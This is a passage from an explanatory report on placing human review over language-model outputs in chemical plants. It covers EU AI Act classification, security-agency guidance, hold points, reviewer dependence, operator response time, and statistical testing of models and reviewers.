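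A component counts as a "safety component" if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever the supplier intended. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified the first condition and excluded systems that only assist users or improve performance. A control-room assistant that its supplier describes as a convenience could therefore fall outside the first condition, but the second might still apply if wrong advice could leave a reactor in a dangerous state.

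For the resin reactor, the likely results are:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts the HAZOP or looks up reaction data | Probably not | It isn't a component of a regulated product, and chemical production isn't in the infrastructure category |
| Assistant that advises operators during alarms | Unclear | It depends on whether the assistant counts as part of a regulated product, and on what happens if its advice is wrong |
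| AI that predicts runaway pressure and shuts the reactor down | Yes, if the vessel needs third-party assessment | It closely matches the Commission's example |
| AI safety function in a compressor | Possibly, but mainly under machinery law | The July amendment moved machinery to a separate regime |

The high-risk duties therefore seem not to cover the earliest uses of a model in the decision process. A model that triggers a shutdown would need human oversight, but one that supplied the temperature that engineers based the shutdown on probably would not. This makes sense as product law, which regulates what manufacturers sell, but it is a poor guide to where an error does the most damage in a chemical plant.

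A company also can't treat the guidelines as final. They were a draft for consultation, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't take a system on the Annex III list out of the high-risk class.

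As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply to anyone. The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for the product-safety route. Even after the deadline, a supplier can keep selling a system that doesn't meet these duties if the supplier lawfully sold the first unit of that model before the deadline and doesn't significantly change the design. An AI shutdown device launched in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without complying with Article 14.

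The Commission must add equivalent requirements for machinery to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the regulation as the main framework now for AI safety functions in machines. This could matter for pumps, compressors and stirrers.

The AI Act already requires companies that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the staff's training and how they will use it. This duty covers engineers who draft a HAZOP with a chatbot. The amended text doesn't require companies to guarantee any particular level of understanding, so a company could hold a course without testing whether anyone can find an error.

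### What security agencies and professional bodies advise

Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have made the most direct official statement on language models and plant safety. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", partly because models can hallucinate, and false information could lead operators to run equipment unsafely.

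This is a clear reason not to let a language model decide whether to trip a reactor. It is less clear whether drafting a HAZOP row counts as a safety decision, since a team still has to accept the row. The agencies say language models typically run in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and most desk studies would fit that description.

When AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest passing those recommendations through the plant's existing process for managing changes. They are more cautious about AI that acts on the controls, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise limiting AI control without a person involved, adding points where a person must intervene, and making sure the plant can fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. "Limiting" is weaker than a ban, so the guidance leaves room for AI to take some automatic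 actions outside safety decisions.

The agencies recommend training the staff who review an AI's output to check it against other sensors and their own senses. They also want companies to compare the rate of false alarms with how often real faults occur, which would have exposed the main weakness of the specialist program in Kim's experiment. None of this guidance is legally binding.

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive applies existing health and safety law to AI. A company that uses AI in a way that could affect safety must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty is binding but, like the OSHA rule, lets the company decide how a person should check a model's output. Major chemical sites there also have duties under the regulations that implemented Seveso III.

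Professional bodies can supply some of this detail. OSHA refers employers to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of AIChE, for detailed guidance on hazard-analysis methods, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) has a similar professional role in the UK. Neither body can make law, but its advice can acquire some legal weight. OSHA requires employers to document that their equipment follows good engineering practice, and its non-mandatory appendix gives AIChE's technical reports on relief vents as an example of such practice. A detailed professional guide to reviewing AI-written hazard studies could gain influence in a similar way, although the OSHA requirement concerns equipment and wouldn't automatically cover the quality of a HAZOP review.

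## Where human review must sit, from reaction data to the control room

The law leaves most of the detail of these reviews to the company, so each plant has to decide which of a model's outputs a person must check before use, and how thoroughly. Checking everything equally isn't practical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as impossible for people to approve every action in an AI agent's longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. In a chemical plant, three questions can settle where those points belong:

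1. Can somebody undo the error before it does harm?
2. If the error reaches the plant, does a protection layer remain that doesn't rely on the same information?
3. Is there time for a person to check the output before it takes effect?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the plant needs a hold point, a step at which work stops until a named person approves it. If both answers are yes, a lighter check is usually enough, such as reviewing a sample of outputs each week.

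A hold point can't work if the reaction leaves no time for someone to check and sign off. The review then has to happen earlier, when engineers decide which responses the plant will allow during a fault. If there is also no other protection layer, the plant needs automatic protection, and a language model should have no part in the decision.

| Model's output | Can somebody undo an error? | Does an independent layer remain? | Is there time to check? | Where review belongs |
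|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction data | Easily at first, but not once engineers have built on it | Often not | Yes | Hold point before the number enters the design basis |
| Hazard study | Yes, until the plant is built | Not against a hazard that the study leaves out | Yes | Hold points during the study and before start-up |
| Trip setting | Yes, if somebody notices before the trip is needed | Only if the relief valve was sized from other data | Yes | Hold point before anyone changes the setting |
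| Operating procedure | Yes, until an operator follows it | Usually, the trip | Yes | Hold point before issue |
| Plant change | Partly | Only if the change doesn't weaken it | Usually | Hold point before the change |
| Fault advice | Yes, until an operator acts on it | Usually, the trip | Sometimes | The operator, or a response approved in advance |
| Direct action | Sometimes | Usually, the trip | Often not | The operator if time allows, otherwise a short list approved in advance |

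Some actions look more reversible than they are. An operator can return the resin reactor's temperature target to its old value in seconds, but can't remove reactant that has already gone in. Correcting a decomposition temperature takes seconds while it is still only in a spreadsheet, but after construction the same correction could require a new relief valve.

The answers also depend on the plant's other equipment. If a trip is the only barrier against a particular accident, its setting needs a stricter review than the table suggests. Similarly, *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls for detailed inspection of a safety instrumented system when it is the only means of reducing a risk.

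### One false number in several layers

Reaction data need the strictest review because one false value can defeat several protection layers at once. In the earlier example, a decomposition temperature entered as 190 °C instead of 140 °C put both the alarm and the trip too high. Engineers might also size the relief valve for boiling solvent alone, because they wouldn't expect the mixture to decompose and give off gas. Comparing the alarm list, the trip settings and the relief calculation wouldn't reveal the error, because all three would agree with the same false value.

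Nuclear engineers have studied a similar problem with test equipment. In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a draft handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how often people make mistakes. In one of the handbook's invented examples, a technician calibrates three settings with the same test equipment and sets up that equipment wrongly once in 100 jobs.

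Half of the mistakes with the shared equipment shift the settings slightly. The technician then always adjusts the first setting wrongly, but has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious when the second needs the same correction. The other half shift the settings by a lot, and the technician almost always notices. All three settings therefore end up wrong about once in 2,000 jobs. Three independent mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in 100, would coincide only once in a million jobs, so sharing the equipment makes a triple failure about 500 times as likely.

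Two settings in a row need the same odd correction, which gives the technician a clue. Engineers who use a false decomposition temperature may not get one, because each calculation works out as expected.

### How much an independent reviewer is worth

The value of a review depends on how often the reviewer misses an error, and on what stops the errors that get through. Suppose a site uses 2,000 model outputs a year, 2% of them are wrong, and 1 in 20 of the wrong ones matters for safety. These are assumed figures, not measurements:

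2,000 × 0.02 × 1/20 = 2 dangerous errors a year

A reviewer who works independently and misses 10% of errors lets through 0.2 a year, or one every five years. But a reviewer who starts from the model's answer may repeat its mistake. THERP calls this dependence, and raises the second person's chance of failure when the first has already failed:

miss rate = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the miss rate of an independent reviewer, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). THERP sets a at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. With k = 0.1, the miss rate is about 15% under low dependence and 23% under moderate. Under high dependence it is (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, so the reviewer misses 1.1 dangerous errors a year.

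The NRC's handbook illustrates levels of dependence with a tax return. Somebody who adds up a column of figures twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat a mistake, so the dependence is high. Adding from bottom to top the second time makes it low. Dependence is complete when an accountant calculates the tax correctly from false but believable records supplied by a client. It is also complete when an engineer checks a relief-valve calculation using only the data the model supplied.

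The table shows how many dangerous errors a year get past every safeguard, assuming the final protection layer, such as a trip, fails 1 time in 100.

| | Independent reviewer | Highly dependent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer works as designed | 0.002 (once in 500 years) | 0.011 (once in about 90 years) |
| Same error disables the final layer | 0.2 (once in 5 years) | 1.1 (about once a year) |

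Losing the final layer makes the result 100 times worse, while losing the reviewer's independence makes it 5.5 times worse. A mediocre review with a reliable trip behind it is therefore safer than a good review with no trip behind it.

A plant can use this to decide where its best reviewers should work. For example, a tenth of the dangerous errors might be in design data and disable the final layer of protection, while that layer still works against the other nine tenths.

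| Where the review is independent | Errors that get past everything |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.120 a year (once in 8 years) |
| Everywhere except design data | 0.112 a year (once in 9 years) |
| Design data only | 0.030 a year (once in 33 years) |
| Everywhere | 0.022 a year (once in 46 years) |

Making only the design-data review independent gives about 92% of the possible improvement, while making all the other reviews independent instead gives almost none.

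These are counts of errors, not accidents. A trip setting that is too high does no harm until something else goes wrong. But an error that upsets the plant every month gives the trip many chances to fail. The calculation also leaves out omissions, which reviewers probably miss more often than false statements.

### How far to trust the THERP figures

THERP describes two tasks done by people, so treating a language model's draft as the first task is an analogy. Its values for dependence are also weakly supported. Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that nobody documented a technical basis for them, and that engineers have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. The NRC published a newer dependence model in 2021 that draws on cognitive science, but according to Yang and Park, the field still relies on the old equations.

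Yang and Park tried to measure dependence with student operators who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. In the example above, that range would mean a miss rate of 28% to 100%, or 0.56 to 2 dangerous errors a year.

The estimates are rough because each comes from only 12 to 16 runs, and one of the 100% values rests on a single student who got both actions wrong. In every pair listed, at least one student failed at both actions, so pairs with little dependence may be missing. The figure of 0.55 is useful for comparing arrangements but too rough to predict how many errors a plant's own reviewers will miss.

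The causes of dependence are more useful to a plant than the exact percentages. SPAR-H is a simplified method based partly on THERP. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence between larger tasks to a mistaken understanding that carries over from one task to the next. A different crew or a long gap between tasks doesn't guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share the same mistaken belief. New information can break the dependence, but only if it is strong enough to change the reviewer's mind. A second engineer from another department may therefore add very little if they read the same model-written summary, but could add a lot if they have the original test record.

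Extra signatures also catch fewer errors than one might expect. When people check an operator's work by watching over their shoulder, the method treats the second checker as at least moderately dependent on earlier checking and the third as at least highly dependent. At those minimum levels, if the first checker is independent and misses 10% of errors, the second misses about 23% of what the first missed, and the third misses 55% of what remains. All three therefore miss about 0.1 × 0.23 × 0.55 = 1.3% of errors, or 1 in 80, compared with 1 in 1,000 for three fully independent checkers. Signing a document differs from watching an operator, but a third signature probably has the same weakness if the signer knows that two people have already signed.

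### What each reviewer needs

The fourth column of the table is the most important. It shows the part of the answer that the reviewer must produce before seeing the model's version, or by a different method.

| Model's output | Reviewer | Evidence needed | What to work out independently | If the reviewer doesn't approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction data | A reaction-safety specialist who didn't prepare the data | The original test record and the exact mixture tested | The decomposition limit and the peak temperature if cooling fails | The number stays out of the design basis until a laboratory tests the mixture |
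| Hazard study | The HAZOP team | Current P&IDs, approved reaction data, past accidents | A list of causes and consequences for each part of the plant | That part of the study stays open, and the plant doesn't start |
| Trip setting | A competent engineer from outside the design team | The source of the limit, the sensor's error, the valve's closing time | The highest setting that still stops the process in time | The old setting stays if it is known to be safe, otherwise the equipment stays shut down |
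| Operating procedure | An operator of that unit and a process engineer | Approved limits, the hazard study, the equipment itself | What happens if somebody skips or reverses a step | The old version stays if it is still correct, otherwise the job waits |
| Plant change | The approver named in the company's procedure, with a specialist for each affected layer | The old and new conditions, and every document that used the old ones | Which protection layers relied on the old conditions | The plant stays as it is |
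| Fault advice | The control-room operator | Live readings, including some the model didn't cite, and the time left | The likely cause, before reading the model's | The operator follows the prepared response or shuts down |
| Direct action | The control-room operator | Forecasts with and without the action, and a way to reverse it | Whether the plant needs any action at all | The software doesn't act, and the trip stays active |

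The independent calculation for the trip setting can be short. Suppose the resin reactor must not pass 110 °C, the temperature can rise by 4 °C a minute, the sensor may read 1 °C low, and the feed valve takes half a minute to close. By the time the valve has closed, the reactor could be 3 °C hotter than the reading that triggered the trip, so the trip must be set no higher than 107 °C, and lower still if the mixture keeps heating after the feed stops. A reviewer who does this calculation will notice that a proposed setting of 109 °C is too high, which they would miss if they only confirmed that it was below 110 °C.

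What happens when a reviewer rejects an action or doesn't answer needs as much thought as the approval itself. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling AI agents in companies, in which some actions, including restarting a safety-critical industrial process, wait for a person's approval. A rejection cancels the action, and if nobody answers in time, the software either cancels it or keeps it on hold. Cancelling or delaying a restart is safe because the plant is already stopped. Halfway through a batch, waiting could be dangerous, and so could stopping the wrong thing. For example, stopping the feed to the resin reactor is usually safe, but stopping the stirrer isn't.

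### The reviewer's evidence pack

Reviewers can't judge an output properly if they have to search for the evidence themselves, so the plant should prepare a short evidence pack for each hold point. For the resin mixture's decomposition temperature, it would contain:

- the proposed value, its unit and what the plant will use it for
- the original calorimetry report, not the model's summary or a quoted sentence
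- the composition of the sample, including catalyst and recycled solvent, beside the composition in the reactor
- a list of every alarm, trip, relief calculation and procedure that would use the value
- at least one piece of relevant evidence that the model didn't have
- a form on which the reviewer writes an independent answer before opening the model's

The third item would reveal when a temperature is correct but belongs to the wrong mixture, an error that a reviewer would miss by only comparing the number with the report. The fourth shows how many protection layers would fail together if the value were wrong. Even a specialist may not realise that an alarm, a trip and a relief valve will all depend on the same number from one test report.

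The fifth item follows from Whaley and Kelly's point about new information. It could be a result from a second calorimetry method, a test on a fresh sample or an old batch record that shows an unexpected temperature rise. If no such evidence exists, the pack should state that, and the reviewer can ask for a test.

Reviewers need discipline to complete the form before looking at the model's answer, which is one click away. The software can help by hiding that answer until the reviewer has entered their own. If the two differ, the reviewer should record why one of them is wrong instead of averaging them. Averaging 140 °C and 190 °C would give 165 °C, which is above the temperature at which the mixture decomposes.

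### How much time an operator has

In a control room, the limit on human review is often time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines that term as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function doesn't act. EEMUA is an engineering users' association whose alarm guide many regulators treat as good practice. An operator usually learns of the failure only when an alarm sounds, so the time available for review is shorter. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as

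time available = (hazardous value − alarm value) / rate of change

If they aren't sure where the danger begins, they use the equipment's design limit as the hazardous value. Suppose the resin reactor's alarm is at 95 °C, its design limit is 110 °C, and the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a minute. The time available is (110 − 95) / 0.5 = 30 minutes.

In that time, the operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 6 to read the model's advice and check it against other instruments, and 4 to cut the feed and confirm that the valve has moved, for a total of 12 minutes. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) recommends that operators finish within half the time available, which is 15 minutes here, so human review seems feasible.

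But a runaway reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. If the rate of temperature rise doubles with every 10 °C, the reactor reaches 110 °C in about 19 minutes instead of 30. Half of that is about 9 minutes, which is too short for the 12-minute response. Akintoye and Harrow use a dynamic simulation to correct their first estimate for this kind of effect, and a plant should do the same before it relies on an operator's check.

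The plant can gain time by setting the alarm lower. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises setting alarms early enough for operators to carry out a defined response. If the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a minute, an alarm at 90 °C would give the operator up to 10 more minutes. But the reactor normally runs at 80 °C, so a lower alarm could also sound during harmless variations, and operators might start to ignore it.

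Published minimum times for operator response differ widely. Bridges wants operators to have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room and more than 10 to respond out in the plant, but these figures are for responses practised until they are second nature. Akintoye and Harrow cite EEMUA's recommendation of 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm. Judging a new explanation from a language model is slower and less predictable than a practised response, so EEMUA's figure is a better starting point for that review. The model's own delay also uses up some of the available time, and in *OperAItor* it sometimes averaged several minutes per decision.

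Some faults leave the operator too little time to respond to an alarm. Akintoye and Harrow applied their method to a distillation column in the design of a para-xylene plant. They simulated hot gas at a compressor, high pressure in the column and a falling liquid level at the column's base. All three faults left the operator less than the recommended minimum response time, so they concluded that an alarm wouldn't be an effective protection layer against any of them.

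### When automatic protection must act alone

If the operator doesn't have enough time to respond, the trip has to work without anyone's approval. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides process safety time into the time before the trip point and the time left for the automatic shutdown to work. If the resin reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute, it takes 5 minutes to get from the alarm at 95 °C to the trip at 105 °C, and another 2.5 minutes to reach 110 °C. An operator could use the first 5 minutes to try to save the batch. The sensor, logic and valve have to complete the shutdown in the last 2.5 minutes, and waiting for a person or a model to confirm the trip would use up that time.

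A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden (2022) writes in *Specifying SIF Response Time* that the choice of half appears to be a judgement about how cautious to be. A plant with a fast or poorly understood reaction may need a larger margin.

Even when an operator has plenty of time to respond, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* normally lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and the operator's response to it. To claim more, the company has to treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector, argues that major-hazard safety must not depend on a person's response to an alarm.

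Bridges is more positive about operators, because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Both views support using the operator as an additional layer in front of the trip, but neither justifies replacing the trip with a language model's advice, however good the advice is.

Bridges also has a rule about independence that a plant could extend to models. If an operator's mistake caused an upset, the company can't count on the same operator to correct it, because the cause of the first mistake, such as tiredness or a faulty instruction, may still be there. Similarly, if a model's advice caused an upset, the operator shouldn't rely on the same model to diagnose it.

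### Responses approved in advance

Engineers can do much of the control-room review months before a fault. Bridges recommends a trouble-shooting guide for every alarm response that counts as a protection layer. A guide covers the immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to fix or bypass the problem. Much of its content can come from the HAZOP. For example, if the HAZOP lists an open bypass valve as a cause, the guide includes a step to make sure the valve is tightly closed.

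For high temperature in the resin reactor, the guide might have the operator stop the feed first, then compare both thermometers, then check the cooling flow and the stirrer motor's current. It could also include a warning against restarting a stopped stirrer until somebody has estimated how much unreacted liquid is in the vessel. An operator in a hurry is unlikely to make that estimate, but the engineers writing the guide have time to think about it.

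A language model can help draft these guides, which need the same review as any other procedure. Its role during a fault can be much smaller. Bridges notes that many companies already let operators open the guide for an alarm with one click in the control system, which needs no language model. A model might still help when 20 alarms sound together and it isn't clear which guide applies. The operator then only has to check whether the model chose the right guide, because engineers have already reviewed the actions in it.

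Bridges writes that proving a prepared response may require one drill per operator per alarm each year, at least at first, and that operators should fail less than 1 time in 10. With 30 operators and 20 such alarms, that is 600 drills a year, which is a good reason to keep the list short. A guide built from a HAZOP also has the same omissions, so if a model left the stirrer out of the study and nobody noticed, the guide probably won't mention it either.

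### The costs of human review

Review takes time, and an engineer who waits two weeks for a test result may be tempted to use the model's number instead. Concentrating review on design data reduces the total time. Reviewing all 2,000 outputs for an hour each would take 2,000 hours a year, more than one full-time job. If 200 of them were design data and got four hours each, and the rest got ten minutes each, the total would be 1,100 hours, and most of the safety benefit would remain, by the earlier calculation.

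Structured workflows may also save time, but they may miss some hazards. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes a limited test in which engineers approved a description of a manufacturing system before a language model suggested its hazards. This took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but the resulting list was less complete than one from experts alone. For a chemical reactor, the time saved would not justify missing a runaway reaction.

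Plants could also save time by relaxing reviews as a model builds a good record. An energy-industry interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) would keep people in every decision at first and gradually withdraw them as confidence grows, and the Singapore Consensus recommends something similar. This is sensible for outputs that are easy to undo. For design data, a clean record builds up too slowly to prove much. If 1 output in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, as in the example, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 is 61%.

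Because dangerous errors are rare, reviewers can also start approving outputs without checking them properly. A reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs to find one dangerous error will expect the next output to be fine. The NRC's handbook compares operators who have seen only normal readings to inspectors on a production line with few defects, who often miss the defects that do occur. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* similarly notes that long periods without incidents can breed complacency across a whole plant.

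Adding more signatures would probably make this worse. The handbook treats a relatively passive second operator as highly dependent on the first, but two operators equally responsible for the panels as only moderately dependent. A few hold points at which the reviewer must produce a number or a list are better, because inventing a peak temperature and a calculation to support it is harder than signing without reading.

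Reviewers also need the power to say no. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of much larger AI risks, approval is little more than a formality when the reviewer lacks good evidence, enough time, or the power to intervene. A junior engineer who receives the reaction data the day before construction starts may have the evidence and formal authority, but little chance of stopping the project. For AI that affects the controls, CISA and its partner agencies recommend contracts that let the company operating the plant control when AI features can be disabled.

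The most serious objection to human review is that a reviewer can block a good action. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment sometimes rejected correct advice, and operators could do the same. How much this matters depends on what protection the plant still has if nobody acts. If it has a working automatic trip, rejecting good advice usually means losing a batch or a few hours' production. If it has no other protection, the plant depends on one person accepting one piece of advice in time, and it needs another automatic layer whether or not it uses a language model.

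For design data, wrongly rejecting a correct value does comparatively little harm. The laboratory repeats a test, which delays the project, but the value then goes into the design basis with better evidence behind it.

In the control room, the plant can reduce the harm from blocked actions by requiring approval for actions that could increase the hazard, but not for shutdown. Adding reactant, raising a temperature target, restarting equipment or weakening a trip should need approval, and shouldn't go ahead if nobody answers. Any operator should be able to start the plant's approved shutdown at any time without approval from a model or a manager. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* points out that no written procedure covers every condition, so operators sometimes have to adapt. With shutdown always available, an operator who doesn't trust the model, the guide or the instruments can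 put the plant in a safe state and work out the cause afterwards.

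## Testing the model and its reviewers before use

The earlier estimate for a site that uses 2,000 model outputs a year assumed that 2% are wrong and that an independent reviewer misses 10% of errors. A plant can measure both rates before anyone acts on an output, but it has no settled procedure to follow. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from NIST, the US standards institute, consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

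### Writing the cases and the answers

The plant should start by writing down exactly what the model may do, specifically enough that an expert can decide in advance what a correct answer is. "Find the decomposition temperature of a named mixture in the approved calorimetry reports and cite the report" is specific enough to test, but "help with process safety" is too broad.

Test cases should come from the plant's own records, such as past questions to the laboratory, change requests, alarm logs and near misses. The cases should include the defects that real files contain, such as a superseded revision, a missing unit, or a report on the wrong mixture. The people who write the prompt shouldn't see all the cases, or they will tune the prompt to fit them.

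Old records also contain errors, so answers copied from them may be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 reference notes on medical consultations against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. An old HAZOP worksheet may be no more reliable, so experts should take the answers from original test reports, drawings and measurements. Two experts should work separately, before seeing any model output, and a third should settle their differences.

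Even carefully written test questions need an audit. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) audited 251 groups of related questions for a benchmark of deliberately easy questions and dropped 115, for reasons including ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers.

The experts should also use written criteria to grade how serious each possible error would be. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of medical details without such criteria, the models agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given written criteria, reached a kappa of 0.66.

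Suppose a test deducts 1 point for a harmless error, 10 for one that could spoil a batch, and 100 for one that could weaken a protection layer. A model with 12 harmless errors loses 12 points, while a model with two errors, one of them dangerous, loses at least 101. These weights are useful for comparing versions of a tool, but the plant needs a separate limit on dangerous errors, so that correct answers about boiling points can't make up for a wrong trip setting.

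### When the right answer is "unknown", "hold" or "escalate"

As in *ADMITBench*, some cases should have no ordinary answer.

| Situation | Right answer |
|---|---|
| No laboratory has heated the mixture until it decomposes | Unknown: ask for a test |
| The product analyser jumps while every other reading stays steady | Hold: leave the plant alone and check the analyser |
| The only remedy the model can find is to bypass a trip | Escalate: refer the problem to someone with the authority to decide |

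Each of these cases needs a matching case in which the model should answer or act. For example, the match for the first case includes a valid test report in the files. Without these matching cases, a model that always answered "unknown" would pass this part of the test even though it would be useless.

### One correct try and sixteen

A model that answers a case correctly once may get it wrong the next time, or when the wording changes. Kelly and colleagues at Google measured this with 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

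The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then used the six answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 tries in total. Those five models averaged 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%, and Claude Opus 5.5, in twelfth place, scored 63% despite being right 91% of the time on a single try.

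If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of groups would be perfect. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The other half came from questions that it got wrong only sometimes, and these are the only errors that repeating a case can expose.

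These percentages don't predict error rates at a plant. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, which makes the test harder than everyday use. People without tools got 91% of a subset right on one try, and nobody tested their consistency. The kinds of error are more informative. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a good reason to include many P&IDs in the test if the model will read them as images. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. The equivalent case at a plant is a valve deliberately installed to fail in the unusual position.

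A plant could run each case five times, with two or three wordings, and count the case as passed only if every answer is acceptable. The tests should use the same model settings as in real work.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the model makes a dangerous error with probability p on each case. The chance that it makes none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

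(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the model makes no dangerous errors in 300 test cases, the plant can say with 95% confidence that its dangerous error rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error, or 4,600 for 99% confidence, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out for safety software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. If the model makes one dangerous error, the 95% upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, so the plant needs roughly 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

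Nuclear engineers have run tests of this size. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes how engineers put the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence. If such software fails during the test, engineers correct it and restart the whole test. A plant that rewrites its prompt after a dangerous error should also restart its test, using new cases, because the rewritten prompt may work only on the case that revealed the error.

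The arithmetic depends on conditions that are harder to meet for a language model than for a protection system. The test cases must resemble future use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs be identical to that in future use, because one rare input that the test left out can make software fail repeatedly. The testers must also detect every failure, because if the model omits something and nobody notices, the test case counts as a pass.

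*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, raises the more basic objection that a generated document is one particular piece of writing, not a sample from a population, so a judgement about one is no evidence about the next. I think this is too strong for narrow, repeated tasks such as looking up a temperature in a report. But it is a fair warning about HAZOP drafts, because 50 good worksheets on simple pumping systems are only weak evidence that the next one, on a reactor, will be good.

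Testing also can't show that a model meets the very low error rates engineers want from protection layers. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases without an error, which would require 50,000 hours of work if experts needed ten minutes to settle each answer. A plant therefore can't use a test of realistic size to justify removing the hold point for reaction data.

### Why similar cases count for less

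Running one case 3,000 times doesn't provide 3,000 independent cases. It shows how the model handles one question. Ten versions of a question about the same calorimetry report have a milder form of this problem, because a model that misreads the report will probably get most of them wrong. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ρ is how strongly results from the same source resemble each other, from 0 (no more than results from different sources) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

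Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula with a small language model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. For variants of the same template, ρ was 0.74. The model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to another when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only 10.

If a plant's cases were that similar, 3,000 clean cases in groups of ten would have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. They would be equivalent to only about 390 independent cases, so the bound would be roughly 1 in 130 instead of 1 in 1,000. But Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.04 on a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. At that value, the 3,000 cases would be equivalent to about 2,200 independent ones. A plant should estimate ρ from a pilot test instead of guessing, and if in doubt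 it should add new reactors, reports and procedures before new wordings. The formula is only a rough guide, and in the mathematics test it underestimated the increase in spread by 13% to 21%.

### Planting errors for the reviewers

A plant can measure how well its reviewers work by giving them outputs that contain known errors. Suppose they catch 54 of 60, or 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for pass/fail results, gives the range of true catch rates that fits this result:

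(c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With c = 0.9, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 80% to 95%. A cautious plant should therefore plan for its reviewers to miss 20% of errors, twice the observed rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports using Wilson intervals. With samples of 15 to 100, they contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while a common resampling method did so only 69% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 100.

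The total can hide a weakness in finding omissions. Suppose the reviewers caught 38 of 40 planted false statements and 16 of 20 planted omissions. The interval for omissions alone runs from 58% to 92%, so the plant would need to test its reviewers on many more omissions before it could rely on them to find such errors.

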